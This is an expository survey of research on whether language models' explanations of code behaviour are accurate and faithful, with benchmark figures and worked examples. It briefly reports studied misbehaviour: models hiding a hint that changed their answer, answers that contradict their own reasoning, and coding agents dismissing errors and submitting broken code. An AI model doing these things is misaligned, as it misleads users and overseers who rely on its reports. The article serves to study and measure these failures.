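# Unfaithful and erroneous steps in language model explanations of code correctness

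## What a code explanation claims, and how it can go wrong

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of the text so far. Programmers use these models to write code and to answer questions about it, such as what a function will return, whether it has a bug, whether a shorter version does the same job, or whether a loop ever ends. The model's final answer is its verdict, and the reasons it writes along with the verdict are its explanation. A step-by-step explanation written before the verdict is a chain of thought.

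People read a model's explanation to decide whether to believe its verdict on the code, or to find the bug. This only works if the reasons given are true and relevant to the verdict. A model can reach the correct verdict for false reasons. It can also describe a program accurately and then give a verdict that contradicts its description.

### What each verdict needs

Predicted outputs are the easiest verdicts to check. In output prediction, a model gets a program and an input and must state what the program returns without running it. Its explanation must match what happens when the program runs on that input. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, count the reasoning as sound when the model predicts the right output and correctly describes the control flow (which lines run, in what order) and the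 data flow (how values get from the input to the result). These claims all concern a single run, so executing the program once is enough to check them.

Calling code correct means claiming that it meets its specification for every allowed input, so the explanation needs a general argument. Incorrectness is easier to prove, since one input with a wrong result is enough, but a useful explanation also has to identify the fault. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) divides the fault into the bug type, meaning the root cause, and the failure symptoms, meaning what visibly goes wrong. A model can describe the symptoms correctly and still get the cause wrong. Security verdicts follow the same pattern, with "safe" in place of "correct".

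Claims of equivalence have the same asymmetry. Two programs are equivalent if they give the same result on every input, so one input on which they differ refutes the claim, but agreement on a thousand inputs doesn't prove it. An explanation of why two programs are equivalent therefore has to show why none of the differences in their code changes the result.

An argument that a loop terminates usually shows that some quantity decreases on every pass and cannot decrease forever. The loop `while n > 0: n = n - 1` ends for any integer `n` because `n` drops by one on each pass and the loop stops once `n` is zero or less. Showing that a loop can run forever requires an input and a reason why the exit condition is never met on that input. Watching the loop run for an hour does not provide that reason. The strictest check on general arguments like these is a verifier, a program that accepts a claim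 about code only if it can prove the claim by fixed rules.

### How an interpreter records a run

A program state is the values of all variables at one point in a run. An execution trace is the sequence of lines executed and the states along the way. JetBrains (2024), a maker of programming tools, also counts the name of the current function and any exception as part of the state, but the variable values are enough for short functions.

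To trace a Python program, a tool can pass a function, known as a callback, to `sys.settrace`. The interpreter, which executes the program, then calls that function repeatedly during the run. According to PyMOTW's *Tracing a Program As It Runs*, a tutorial, the callback receives the stack frame (the interpreter's record of the function in progress, including its local variables), the type of event, and a value that depends on the event. The callback records the line number and copies the variables. Because a "line" event fires before the line runs, the line's effect appears in the next record. Python also has a newer interface for this, and its events include calls, returns and the direction of each branch, according to Python documentation's *sys.monitoring*. Benchmark builders use such traces as an answer key. *CoRE* (2026), for instance, takes the runtime values of all variables from a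 Python trace and asks models about the states in the middle of a run.

Here is a function that checks whether a string is the acronym of a list of words:

```python
1  def isAcronym(words, s):
2      res = ''
3      for w in words:
4          res += w[0]
5      return res == s
```

For `isAcronym(['an', 'apple'], 'a')` the callback would record this:

| Line about to run | `w` | `res` |
|---|---|---|
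| 2 | unset | unset |
| 3 | unset | `''` |
| 4 | `'an'` | `''` |
| 3 | `'an'` | `'a'` |
| 4 | `'apple'` | `'a'` |
| 3 | `'apple'` | `'aa'` |
| 5 | `'apple'` | `'aa'` |

A final "return" event has the value `False`, because `'aa'` does not equal `'a'`. A model can also write a table like this, but its table is a claim that is correct only if it matches the interpreter's.

### Four combinations

An explanation is sound if every step is true of the program and the steps support the verdict. It is flawed if any step is false or unsupported, or if a step the argument needs is missing. Combining sound and flawed explanations with right and wrong verdicts gives four cases.

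Two combinations are unsurprising, a correct verdict with a sound explanation and a wrong verdict with a flawed one. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska give an example of each on the same problem. The function starts with the set `{1}`, adds numbers while the set has fewer than `n` members, and returns the sum. With `n = 1` the set is already full, so the answer is 1. SemCoder traced this correctly, explaining that the condition `1 < 1` is false, so the loop does not execute and the sum is 1. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote that "since `n` is 1, the loop will run once", and this mistake led it to add 2 to the set and answer 3.

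The third case is a right verdict with a flawed explanation. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska gave the model CodeGemma a one-line version of `isAcronym`, with the same input as in the table above. CodeGemma correctly answered `False`, but its explanation gave the acronym as "an apple", the two words joined by a space, which the function never builds. It then said that the first letter of each word in the list is "a", "but the first letter of the string is 'a'", and concluded that the function should return `False`. These letters match, which if anything points to `True`. The function actually returns `False` because the two first letters join to make "aa", which does not appear in the reply.

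Mistral, another model, also answered `False`, on the loop version, and explained that the first letter of "apple" is not "a". A model that reasons this badly can still get a yes-or-no question right, because random guessing is correct half the time.

The same problem shows how hard it is to separate sound from flawed reasoning in practice. GraniteCode first answered `True`. After being told this was incorrect, it switched to `False`, the only answer left, and explained that the first letters of the words are "an", when they are "aa". Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present this second reply as sound reasoning. Its general account of what the function does is fine, but the reply is flawed on a strict reading of their own definition.

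The fourth case is the reverse: the reasons are right and the verdict is wrong. Suppose a model has to judge whether this function returns the largest number in a non-empty list of integers:

```python
def largest(nums):
    best = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Suppose it replies: "`best` starts at 0, so if all the numbers are negative, nothing replaces it and the function returns 0, which is not in the list. The code is correct." The first sentence is true. On `[-3, -1]`, for example, the function returns 0 when it should return -1. Strictly speaking, this explanation is not sound either, because its steps support the opposite verdict. (If the steps were all true and supported the verdict, the verdict would be right.) This case differs because a reader who ignores the verdict can learn from the reasons that the code is wrong.

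The example is invented, but models do make errors like it. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska asked GPT-5.2 for the largest product of any group of numbers from the list -4, -5, -4. It answered 80, but the explanation below the answer calculated the product of all three as -80. The correct answer is 20. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) has a category for coding agents (models that edit and run code by themselves) that notice an error in their final run, wrongly dismiss it as unimportant and submit the broken code. Outside programming, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models wrote identical reasoning for both questions and failed to reverse the yes or no. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they found this "answer flipping" in 84% of the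 45 inconsistent pairs they read by hand.

### Error and unfaithfulness

An explanation can be checked against the model as well as the program. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's verdict, whether or not its steps are true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that also distinguishes faithfulness from correctness about the task, describing a correct argument for an answer as "independent of a model decision-making process".

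An explanation can be wrong without being unfaithful. Qwen2.5-Coder incorrectly wrote that the loop runs once, then answered 3, which follows from that claim. This does not prove that the written steps caused the answer, but nothing in the reply suggests that it came from anything else.

An explanation can also be unfaithful without containing an error. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, show a small Llama model that answered E to a multiple-choice maths question. When the prompt also hinted at B, the correct option, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. A reader checking the derivation line by line would find no error in it, although the hint had changed the model's answer. In code, a comment such as `# returns False` could have the same effect if the model copied its answer from the comment and then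 wrote an accurate account of the run.

A language model writes from left to right, so text that comes after the answer cannot have produced it. CodeGemma printed `False` before its explanation, so the erroneous explanation, including the sentence about "an apple", did not cause the verdict. An explanation written after the answer might still describe the model's computation accurately, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this is not guaranteed. The same caution applies to reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has trained to write long chains of thought before answering, because the explanation below the answer is a separate text from the chain of thought.

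An explanation can be unfaithful even if the model writes it before the answer. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), a plain-language account from a Canadian AI institute, describes experiments in which researchers removed part or all of the chain of thought before the model answered. On easy benchmarks, accuracy hardly changed, so the steps made little difference to the answers.

A reader can find an error by checking the explanation against the program. Unfaithfulness is harder to detect because it depends on the process inside the model. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, that process is not directly observable, so every test uses a proxy. Han, Lee and Do (2026) offer one in *RFEval*. They require that the reasoning, explanation and answer take the same position, unless the text identifies what caused a change, and that inserting contrary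 reasoning changes the model's position. By this standard, the reply about `largest` is unfaithful even though each of its steps is true, because the stated reasons cannot explain the answer "correct".

Unfaithful and erroneous steps are hardest to tell apart when the verdict is wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues dropped wrong answers from their analysis of maths and science problems for this reason. Angdembay and colleagues measured the difficulty by testing detectors on chains of thought that human experts had labelled, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On wrong answers, none of the automatic metrics did detectably better than guessing. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text, scored 0.68 on wrong answers and 0.83 on right ones.

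In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled the faithfulness of more than a thousand chains of thought by looking for outward signs such as skipped steps. The questions covered logic, facts, maths and biology, but not code. Among the wrong answers, 189 had faithful reasoning and 204 had unfaithful reasoning. Among the right answers, 605 were faithful and 185 were unfaithful. The 189 are honest mistakes, and treating every error as proof of unfaithfulness would mislabel them.

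### How often, out of what

Suppose a model judges 100 programs and an expert reads all the explanations, with this result:

| | All steps true | Flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong verdict | 5 | 55 | 60 |

The model gave a right verdict with a flawed explanation 10 times, and the rate depends on what that count is divided by. These cases are 25% of the right verdicts, which is the relevant figure for someone who knows the verdict is right and wonders whether to trust the reasons. They are 10% of all attempts. They are also 15% of the flawed explanations, which is how likely the verdict is to be right when a reader has spotted a false step. A more accurate model could have a lower share of flawed explanations among its right verdicts and still produce more such cases in total, because it has more right verdicts.

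Published figures use all of these denominators and a few others. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of hardware designs, audited the explanations behind 1,309 correct detections, meaning buggy designs that a model had flagged as buggy. It left out correct designs that a model had rightly passed. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) had annotators read only the runs that ended in failure and mark the statement where the reasoning first departed from the real execution. Its results help explain how models go wrong, but they can't be used to measure how often models are right by luck. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over documents, 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. This is the third kind of rate, calculated over flawed explanations. *GRACE* counts a step as unfaithful if it is false or if the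 source does not support it, which is closer to error as defined above.

How common right answers with unfaithful reasoning seem can depend heavily on the denominator. Shen and colleagues count 185 of them, which is 23% of the right answers, 16% of all chains and 48% of the unfaithful chains. The count is also uncertain. Angdembay and colleagues counted the labels in the released data and found 107 such cases among 789 right answers, or 14% instead of 23%.

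An explanation can be scored as a whole or step by step, and the two methods can give different results. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) describes a model whose trace of a program was largely correct until it miscounted some characters, which made its final answer wrong. This explanation fails when scored as a whole, even though most of its steps are correct.

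## Experts reading explanations of predicted output

The simplest way to find out how often a model gives flawed reasons for a right answer is to have programmers compare those reasons with what the program does.

### Right answers

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested nine models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark with 479 Python programs from programming contests. Each model received a function and an input, filled in the output, and explained its prediction. After a wrong answer, the model was told it was incorrect and tried again, for up to five rounds or five minutes. Mistral and SemCoder don't support a second turn, so they had one attempt.

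Experts with strong programming backgrounds then read the replies without knowing which model had written them. They gave every explanation of a right answer three independent labels and settled disagreements afterwards. The nine models produced about 2,400 right answers, so the experts assigned over 7,000 labels. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska excluded a second benchmark of 800 programs from this review because of its size.

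The last column in this table is the product of the two before it.

| Model | Parameters | Right answers (% of programs) | Flawed explanation (% of right answers) | Right answer, flawed explanation (% of programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2 | 3 billion | 38.6 | 55.1 | 21 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 32.6 | 50.0 | 16 |
| CodeGemma | 7 billion | 33.2 | 44.7 | 15 |
| GraniteCode | 8 billion | 34.9 | 43.1 | 15 |
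| SemCoder | 7 billion | 48.0 | 16.1 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 62.6 | 10.3 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 billion | 50.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | closed model | 97.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini-3 | closed model | 100.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Half of Mistral's right answers had flawed explanations. Since Mistral was right on only a third of the programs, it gave a right answer with a flawed explanation on about 16% of all programs. Qwen2.5-Coder was right almost twice as often and did this on about 6% of programs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 each did it on one program (0.2%).

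In their abstract, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska give the flawed share for models trained on code as "between 10% and 50%". The range should start at 3.0%, the share for Qwen3-Coder, which they class as one of these models.

The four models with shares above 40% are all small by current standards, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Size can't be the only factor, though, because SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder are just as small and did much better. It may also matter whether a model answers before or after it explains. In the sample replies that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska print, SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder trace the program first and answer at the end, while the four weaker models answer first and explain afterwards. If a model traces first, a mistake in the trace will usually make the answer wrong too, and the reply then isn't counted. If it answers first, a mistake in the explanation can't change the answer.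 This is only a guess, since few replies are printed. GPT-5.2 also answered first in its printed exchange, yet nearly all its explanations of right answers were sound.

The retries also make the numbers harder to interpret. When a function returns `True` or `False`, telling the model that it was wrong gives the answer away, as happened with GraniteCode on `isAcronym`. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska separate first attempts from later ones for sound explanations but not for flawed ones, so some of Llama3.2's 55.1% may come from second or third tries at questions with few possible answers. Only Mistral's and SemCoder's figures are unaffected. On the first try, Llama3.2 gave a right answer with a sound explanation for 10% of the programs.

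They call a right answer with a flawed explanation a "correct guess", but the labels don't show that the model guessed. The experts judged only whether the explanation described the program accurately. A model may compute an answer correctly and then describe the computation badly, and reading the description won't reveal that.

#### How strict the labels were

Having three labels per reply protects against one reader's mistake, but it doesn't help if all the readers are lenient in the same way. There is some sign that they were, since two of the appendix's three examples of sound reasoning after feedback contain false statements about the run. In one, GraniteCode claims that the first letters of "an" and "apple" are "an".

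The other example is from Llama3.2. The function counts the distinct whole numbers covered by a list of ranges, and the input was `[[1, 3], [5, 8]]`. These ranges cover 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so the answer is 7. Llama3.2 first answered 8. After the feedback it answered 7, explaining that the first range includes 1 and 2 and the second includes 5, 6, 7 and 8. This explanation misses the 3 and lists only six numbers, so it doesn't support the answer, yet it appears as an example of sound reasoning.

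The experts used SemCoder's correct trace of the loop that never runs as their example of sound reasoning at the first attempt, but even this trace begins with a false claim. SemCoder wrote that the function adds up the first `n` positive integers no larger than `target`. For `n = 2` and `target = 3`, that would give 1 + 2 = 3, but the function skips 2 and returns 4. The experts could reasonably ignore this error because their definition concerns the run on the given input, which SemCoder described correctly. The errors in the Llama3.2 and GraniteCode replies are harder to excuse because they concern the run itself.

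If the experts passed many replies like these, the real flawed shares are higher than reported, at least for the weaker models. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska don't report how often the three labels agreed, which would have given some idea of how hard the judgements were. The labels also have no grades of severity, so a miscounted letter counts the same as a completely invented account of the program.

#### Old benchmarks

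Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that GPT-5.2, Gemini-3 and Qwen3-Coder may have trained on LiveCodeBench or on overlapping data. The benchmark dates from 2024, and the two closed models came out at the end of 2025. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska treat the other models as older than the benchmark. But the technical report for Qwen2.5-Coder appeared in September 2024, six months after the LiveCodeBench paper, so the warning could apply to that model too.

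Contamination would inflate accuracy, but it could raise or lower the flawed share. A model that had memorised an answer might still describe the run badly, which would raise the share. The training data could also have included worked explanations, which would lower it. Qwen3-Coder got only half of the programs right, so it can't have memorised much of the benchmark, and its low flawed share is probably not due to memorisation.

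The same authors also rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour, which tests memorised answers more directly.

### Correct bug fixes with wrong simulations

Earlier evidence comes from bug repair, where models answer with a corrected program, which is checked by running tests. In *CodeMind*, Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand (2024) gave models short Python functions with bugs that people had planted. The prompt described what the function should do and included a test that exposed the bug. The models had to reason about the failing test and then write the fix.

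One of the functions, for example, should return the product of the odd digits of a number, or 0 if there are none. It starts with `product` at 1, goes through the digits in a loop, and runs this line for each odd one:

```python
product *= product * int_digit
```

This line mistakenly multiplies `product` by itself as well as by the digit. For 5576543 the function should return 5 × 5 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 2625, but it returns a number with 23 digits. Gemini-1.5-Pro's fix was correct, but its explanation put the bug in a different part of the code. When it traced the test, it left out one of the 5s and got 525, which matches neither the buggy function's output nor the correct one.

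GPT-4 did something similar with a function that measures how deeply brackets are nested. The buggy code lowers the recorded maximum at each closing bracket instead of the current depth. GPT-4 criticized the test input for having no spaces between groups of brackets, asserted an output that the buggy code does not produce, and then repaired the function.

Fixes like these are possible because a model can write the correct code from the description alone. "The product of the odd digits" is enough to rewrite the faulty line without the trace of the failing test. In output prediction, the model gets no such description, although it can infer a lot from a function's name.

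A later revision of *CodeMind* adds newer models and examines correct repairs by models that had failed other tasks on the same program, such as predicting its output. It counts 27 of 60 repairs as suspicious where the model had failed all three other tasks, and 114 of 288 sampled repairs where it had failed one or two. Newer models did not always do better. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 14 of 25 repairs were counted as suspicious, compared with 2 of 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

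These shares (45% and 40%) come only from cases where the model had already shown some misunderstanding of the program, so the rate among all correct repairs is probably lower. The standard is also demanding in one respect, because a repair counts as suspicious if the model states the test's output without working through the run, even if the stated output is right. Such an explanation is missing a step, but a good argument for a fix needs to identify the fault and may not need a trace.

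### Wrong answers

The authors of *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, published in November 2025, read the opposite half of the data. They tested four reasoning models on 427 programs, 164 from a benchmark called HumanEval+ and 263 of the medium and hard problems in LiveCodeBench. Each program had twelve inputs:

- five regular inputs, taken from the benchmark's own tests
- five edge inputs, such as empty strings and the largest allowed values
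- two invalid inputs, such as a string where the program needs a number, which the model should recognise as an error

This gave 20,496 predictions, of which 1,716 were wrong. The models failed on 5.9% of regular inputs, 10.8% of edge inputs and 8.5% of invalid ones. The gap between regular and edge inputs was largest for OpenAI's o4-mini (which the paper sometimes calls GPT-4o), which failed 50 times on regular inputs and 191 times on edge inputs. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were about twice as good as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet at spotting invalid inputs.

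Three authors independently labelled each failure at two levels. The statement-level label marks the line of the program where the model's account first departs from the real run. The trace-level label explains why the whole account went wrong. Three more authors reviewed the labels, and the group then sorted similar failures together into nine categories. The counts below cover the four models on regular and edge inputs. The paper gives no such breakdown for invalid inputs.

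| Category | Example | Regular | Edge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) worked out as 9 | 191 | 479 | 48% |
| Indexing | running a loop that has no iterations | 72 | 55 | 9% |
| Misreported final output | right result, copied out wrongly | 50 | 66 | 8% |
| Skipped statements | leaving out updates inside a loop | 59 | 54 | 8% |
| No checking of facts or logic | treating 2639 as prime | 36 | 63 | 7% |
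| Misread input | wrong length of a string | 26 | 71 | 7% |
| Control flow | wrong result for an `if` condition | 35 | 54 | 6% |
| Built-in functions | wrong result for an MD5 hash | 21 | 34 | 4% |
| Hallucination | inventing a "time limit exceeded" error | 5 | 29 | 2% |

Miscalculations account for nearly half of the failures, and for more than half on edge inputs. The authors write that control flow errors come next, followed by indexing errors, but control flow ranks seventh in their own counts. In the statement-level labels, about half of the first mistakes occur in plain assignments and arithmetic, which is consistent with models that follow the program but miscalculate.

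The third row is the closest these studies come to measuring right reasons with a wrong verdict. In one case, Gemini worked through the program correctly and reached the string "aaayyyaba", then reported "aaayyyaab". Such failures were rare with these models. The 116 cases make up 8% of the labelled failures but only 0.7% of all predictions on regular and edge inputs.

The researchers also tested whether the miscalculations caused the wrong answers. For 439 failures from the computation category, they wrote a line of Python that did the failed calculation correctly, then gave the model its own reasoning up to that point with the correct value. The number of wrong answers fell to 181, so the repair worked in 59% of cases. In the rest, the model often made other mistakes later or failed to use the value it was given. There was no comparison group in which the models tried again without help,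 so some of the 59% may be luck on a second attempt.

The models also gave 18,780 correct answers, which the annotators did not read. If just 1% of those contained a false step, the data would include nearly 190 such cases.

### Code from real projects

Most of the programs in these studies are short and self-contained. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, built a benchmark that also includes methods from popular Python projects, which call other methods and pass complicated objects. They tested five models, each in a version with more reasoning and a version with less. On the 250 simpler problems, the models predicted the output correctly 72% of the time on average. On the 250 more complex ones, the average was 36%, and the best model, Gemini-3-Pro, reached 44%.

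That is far below the 100% that Gemini-3 scored on LiveCodeBench. The finding that the best models' right answers almost never come with flawed explanations is therefore based on programs that those models find easy. The share of right answers with flawed explanations could be quite different on harder code, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure it because they too read only failures.

Experts read the models' chains of thought for 400 failures. Half came from output prediction and half from input prediction, where the model sees the output and has to find an input that produces it. The experts first grouped the failures by features of the code, such as many conditions, deep nesting or calls to other methods, then drew 40 at random from each of the five groups for each task. From their reading, they identified 18 categories of failure.

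The researchers chose a sample of 40 because it is enough to notice any problem that affects at least a tenth of a group. It gives only a rough idea of how common each problem is, and they don't report shares for the 18 categories. They do report counts for the five large groups, but these need careful interpretation. For example, the 811 output prediction failures under "conditional statements" are failures on code with many conditions, and the model may have made its mistake in another part of that code.

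They found that accuracy falls as code gets more complex, on every measure they used. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* found the reverse in one respect: the programs its models failed on had fewer branches and loops on average than the ones they got right. This may be because the failures in that paper are mostly bad arithmetic on awkward inputs, which can happen in a three-line function, whereas models fail in other ways on code from real projects.

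Most of the errors in the examples from real projects are small but have large effects. Gemini-3-Pro had to evaluate a function on `nan`, the special value for "not a number". The first `if` checks for this value and returns it. Gemini-3-Pro treated `nan` as an ordinary finite number, skipped the rest of the condition and predicted `None`. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out how many times a loop would run but started the counter at 1 instead of 2. This made other variables wrong too, and the model predicted an error that the program never raises.

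An early version of CWM, an open model for research on code, made a subtler mistake. Its explanation correctly stated that a setting was off, that the function would take its first branch, and that it would return its input unchanged. The input was the string `"0"`, but the model's answer was the number `0`. Liu and colleagues class this as an error about types, and their test rejects the answer. Another reader could say that the reasoning was right and only the final answer was wrong.

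## Comparing claimed program states with a real run

Expert reading is slow, and some of the labels in the LiveCodeBench review look lenient. If a claim is about program states, a script can check it instead.

The researcher starts with a recorded trace of the program's run on a chosen input. They pick a point in the run and a variable, such as `res` just before line 5 of `isAcronym`, and have the model state the variable's value there without running the code. A script compares the answer with the trace. For the list `['an', 'apple']`, the trace has `'aa'`, so the script would reject CodeGemma's "an apple" without an expert's help.

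The researcher can get the model's claim about a program state by asking a separate question, or by taking it from the explanation that came with the verdict. A wrong answer to a separate question shows that the model got the state wrong when asked, but not that the explanation was flawed, because the explanation may never have mentioned that state. Answers to separate questions are much easier to mark, though, and most of the evidence below comes from them.

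### REval and its consistency score

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, introduced an early benchmark of this kind, called REval. It asks four questions about a line in a program:

1. Does the line run on this input?
2. What value and type does a certain variable have after it?
3. Which line runs next?
4. What does the program output?

The incremental consistency score is based on the assumption that each question depends on the one before, so a model that gets the variable wrong shouldn't get the output right. It gives full credit for four right answers, 1/2 if only the last is wrong, 1/4 if only the first two are right and 1/8 if only the first is. Every other pattern gets nothing, and the average is multiplied by 100.

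GPT-4-Turbo, the best of 15 models, answered 88.4% of the first set of questions correctly, and 71.4%, 57.7% and 82.6% of the next three sets. Its consistency score was 42.5, compared with an average of 10.3 for all the models.

Both contradictions and plain mistakes lower the score. A model that gets all four questions wrong scores zero without contradicting itself. A better test compares GPT-4-Turbo's score with what it would get if its four answers were unrelated. Multiplying its accuracies gives a 30% chance of four right answers (0.884 × 0.714 × 0.577 × 0.826), and partial credit for the three other patterns that earn any brings the expected score to about 35. GPT-4-Turbo got 42.5. The same calculation gives about 15 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 20.6. Both models scored higher than unrelated answers would, which suggests that their answers were linked to some degree, though the comparison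 is approximate because REval averages output accuracy over programs and inputs rather than lines. Part of that link may exist only because some programs are easy and a model gets every question about them right.

GPT-4-Turbo predicted the program's output correctly far more often than it predicted the next line to run, although by the authors' reasoning a wrong path should lead to a wrong output.

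One explanation is that the models don't work out all four answers from a single simulated run. Another is that the questions depend on each other less than the authors assume. In one example, a function finds the largest prime factor of 15, and the models are asked which line runs after `largest = max(largest, j)`. This is the last statement in a loop, so Python always goes back to the `for` line, whatever the variables hold. GPT-3.5-Turbo and CodeLlama-34B chose the `return` line instead. A model could still get the output, 5, from the function's description, which is printed in the code, so a wrong path and a right output don't contradict each other here.

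### Outputs and probes in CoRE

*CoRE* (Findings of ACL 2026) applies the idea to newer models and harder questions. It has 60 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, 255 working solutions written by models, and 243 probes, which are questions about a value or condition in the middle of a run. Eight models predicted the output of every solution on every test input, about 33 outputs per problem, and answered the probes.

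Each problem P gets three scores:

- I(P) is 1 if the model predicts every output correctly, and 0 otherwise.
- Ws(P) is the share of the problem's probes that the model answers correctly.
- RCS(P) = I(P) × Ws(P), which the authors call the reasoning consistency score.

The published figures are percentages averaged over the problems. GPT-5 scored 84.62 on I and 18.96 on Ws when it had to answer directly, and 87.91 and 64.93 when the prompt asked it to execute the program step by step first. The paper's term for the first result is "superficial execution", meaning that the model gets outputs right without reasoning correctly about the states in between.

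The two averages can't establish this by themselves, since the right outputs and the wrong probes might belong to different problems. The third score makes it possible to check. Suppose there are n problems and the model gets all the outputs right on m of them. RCS is zero on the other problems, so:

average RCS = (sum of Ws over the m problems) / n

average I = m / n

Dividing the first by the second gives the average probe accuracy on problems where every output was right. For GPT-5, this is 18.8% (15.93 / 84.62) with direct answers and 63.4% (55.75 / 87.91) with a chain of thought.

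GPT-5 missed many probes on problems whose outputs it had right, but its accuracy on those probes barely differed from its overall probe accuracy of 19.0% and 64.9%. With a chain of thought, it did better on the problems where it got some output wrong, answering about 76% of those probes correctly. The 76% is a rough figure because there are few such problems, but a model that follows a program well should do better on both outputs and probes.

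The table repeats the calculation for all eight models. The last column is average probe accuracy on the problems whose outputs were all right.

| Model | Direct: I | Direct: Ws | Chain of thought: I | Chain of thought: Ws | RCS / I, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85 | 19 | 88 | 65 | 63 |
| o3 | 84 | 10 | 82 | 68 | 66 |
| Claude-4.5 | 66 | 62 | 68 | 64 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 | 68 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
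| Claude-3.7 | 12 | 62 | 56 | 63 | 67 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 42 | 28 | 52 | 65 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 63 | 34 | 63 | 54 |
| Qwen-3 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 19 | 22 |

#### What the probes measure

With a chain of thought, seven of the eight models score between 63 and 68 on the probes, although their output scores range from 34 to 88. Letting Claude-3.7 reason first raised its output score from 12 to 56 but changed its probe score by one point. This suggests that the probes don't measure how well a model follows a run, since better models should then score higher on them.

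Some of the probes may be faulty, which would limit every model to a similar score. Five models, all of which also took the test, wrote the probes from recorded traces. They were instructed to find the most error-prone step in the trace and copy the answer from it. One of the examples in their prompt is ambiguous. The program adds up a matrix row by row and moves on from a row when it reaches -1. The question, which mentions "the input row [10, -1, 5]", is what `total` equals immediately after the break. The expected answer is 16, because an earlier row had already brought the total to 6. A model that took this row as the whole input would answer 10.

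Five experts checked whether the probes were logically correct and agreed closely with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper doesn't report how well people answer the probes. A list of the probes that all the strong models missed would help find faulty ones, because all of those models should get a faulty probe wrong.

Some probes are also easier to answer than the program's output is to predict. One example in the *CoRE* repository uses a function that counts the digit 7 in numbers below `n` divisible by 11 or 13. For `n = 10000` the function returns 639. The probe asks for the count just after the function processes 77, which is 2, and a model can find that by checking a dozen or so numbers.

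The direct-answer scores are stranger. GPT-5, o3, Gemini-2.5 and Qwen-3 score between 9 and 28 on the probes, while the Claude and DeepSeek models score above 60. Claude-3.7 scores far higher on programs whose outputs it gets wrong than GPT-5 does on programs whose outputs it gets right. On the probes labelled "logic", GPT-5 scored 25% and o3 scored 10%. The paper's sample question for this label asks whether a condition is true or false, and guessing would get half of those right. Scores this low suggest a problem other than poor reasoning. Perhaps the grader didn't accept the form of the answers, but this remains a guess because the paper prints its prompts for output prediction and not for the probes.

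The published percentages also don't match the stated number of problems. With 60 problems, a share of problems should be a multiple of 1/60, or of 1/180 after averaging the three runs that the paper describes. But 84.62% is 77/91, and 87.91% is 80/91. All 80 published values of I and of the strict probe score (the share of problems with every probe right) are multiples of 1/91. The paper also counts 77 arithmetic probes, but the scores for that type match a total of 54. The repository lists 60 tasks and 243 probes, as the paper does, and its description doesn't mention 91. The results may come from a different version of the data than the one the paper describes. Until the difference is explained, the exact percentages deserve less trust than the general pattern.

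*CoRE* also tested a method in which the model revises its reasoning after feedback on its output. When the feedback rejected a correct output, models readily changed intermediate steps that had been right. The retries in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's test may have had a similar effect.

### Turning a state question into an output question

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, avoid ambiguous wording by changing the program instead of writing a question about it. They insert code that prints certain variables at a chosen point, called a checkpoint, and then stops the run. The model has to predict what the modified program prints. The inserted code determines when the variables are printed, so the prompt doesn't need phrases like "the second iteration", which can be ambiguous.

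The benchmark has 400 cases based on 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly from programming contests. For each case, the model predicts the program's final output on two inputs, one that produces a short run and one that produces a longer run. For the longer run, it also predicts the program's state partway through a loop and just after that loop. The model answers each question in a fresh session without tools.

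One of the contest programs reads a string of 0s and 1s and counts certain substrings. Its main loop, shortened and with the variables renamed, works like this:

```python
for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
```

The short input, `00110`, gives 9. The long input, `01` repeated 501 times, takes 1,002 passes through the loop and gives 251,502. After 501 passes, `total` is 63,250 and `ones` is 500. After the last pass, `ones` is 2.

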